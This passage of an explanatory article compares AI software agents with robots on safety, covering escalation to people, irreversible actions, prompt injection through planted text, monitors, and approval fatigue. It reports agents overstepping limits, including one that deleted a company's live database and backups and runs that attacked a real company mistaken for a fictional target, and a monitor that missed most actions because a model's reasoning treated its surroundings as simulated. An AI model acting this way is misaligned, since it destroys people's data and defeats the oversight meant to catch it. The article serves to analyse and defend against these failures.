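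Other researchers have applied these methods to software. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a group of AI models should pass a question to a person. Its ethics statement warns that the method does not guarantee safety in any single case or subgroup, and that users need to monitor for changed conditions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) deals with agents' use of tools and divides the risk by role instead of relying on one overall figure, which can hide a serious weakness. If 98 percent of an agent's actions are file reads with a 1 percent error rate, and 2 percent are deletions with a 50 percent error rate, the overall error rate is only about 2 percent.

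### Where agents differ from robots

Pausing usually causes fewer problems for a software agent than for a robot, which can block a curb ramp while it waits. But a pause can still leave a task half done. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, neither database will be complete. Programmers often avoid this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent can also check that it has the information and permissions for the whole job before it changes anything, much as a robot should check for room beyond the last rail.

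Software agents can also test actions on a copy first and undo many of their mistakes, while a robot that breaks a pane of glass can't reverse the damage. Anthropic had Claude estimate, from limited context, how many of roughly a million actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. The estimate was only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 actions.

Undoing a mistake also requires an intact backup. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. An agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent could reach both, so one mistake removed the data and the means of restoring it, a common-cause failure.

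A security robot's low speed protects the people around it, but a software agent can take many actions in the time a person takes to read about one. The closest equivalent to a speed limit is to work in small batches, for example by changing ten records and checking them before changing the next thousand.

Companies can also run many copies of the same agent, and the copies may share the same weakness. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs all mistook the same real company for the fictional target, so an operator comparing them would have found that they agreed. Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested a monitor built on another Claude model on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about half.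 As with sensors and glass, a second check is much more useful if it uses different evidence.

Deliberate deception is probably the largest difference. People sometimes kick or flip delivery robots, but obstacles such as bus shelters aren't designed to fool them. An agent that reads web pages, emails and files may encounter text that someone planted to make it misbehave. Huang and colleagues list several tests of such attacks but study only honest but incomplete instructions, so their results don't show how agents cope with deception. Conformal prediction gives little protection against these attacks, because an attacker can look for cases that the calibration missed.

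Restricting what an agent can reach helps against both honest mistakes and planted instructions, much as Amazon's fenced floors keep people away from its robots. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. But something other than the model's instructions has to enforce the restriction. In these incidents, the instructions described a barrier that didn't exist, which gave the models a reason to treat everything they could reach as part of the exercise.

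### When people stop reading the questions

People who see too many permission requests start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. This is the case against responding to these failures by making agents ask before every action. Claude Code users approve 93 percent of its permission requests, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite. The share of sessions in which users let it act with no manual approval rises from about 20 percent among newer users to over 40 percent among those with 750 sessions. People can stop paying attention even when they have plenty of time to answer, which Waymo's overloaded assistants did not.

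A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 93 percent of the proposed actions were sensible, a careful reader would approve 93 percent of them. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. It interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action.

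That argument is reasonable when a programmer is watching the screen, but much weaker when the agent works unattended. In the cybersecurity incidents, no person intervened between the models' actions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision, although this doesn't make its data wrong.

Fewer, better-chosen questions could help with both problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 200 requests a day, one of them dangerous, and that a tired user reads one in ten. The user has a 10 percent chance of reading the dangerous one. If the harness instead shows only the ten riskiest requests, includes the dangerous one 80 percent of the time, and the user reads nine in ten, the chance is

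0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent.

The result depends on how well the harness selects the requests. The model's own doubt is a poor guide, because the possible damage had little effect on agents' behavior in Ji and colleagues' tests. They recommend requiring confirmation for irreversible or far-reaching actions, with a separate control in the operating system in case the model or harness fails.

Developers also have to be careful about how they train agents to ask fewer questions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one whose training penalized unnecessary clarifying questions and left out exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible. Employees found that version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on the company's alignment tests. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's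 unusually poor behavior. Because the company made both changes in the same version, it is unclear whether the penalty also contributed.
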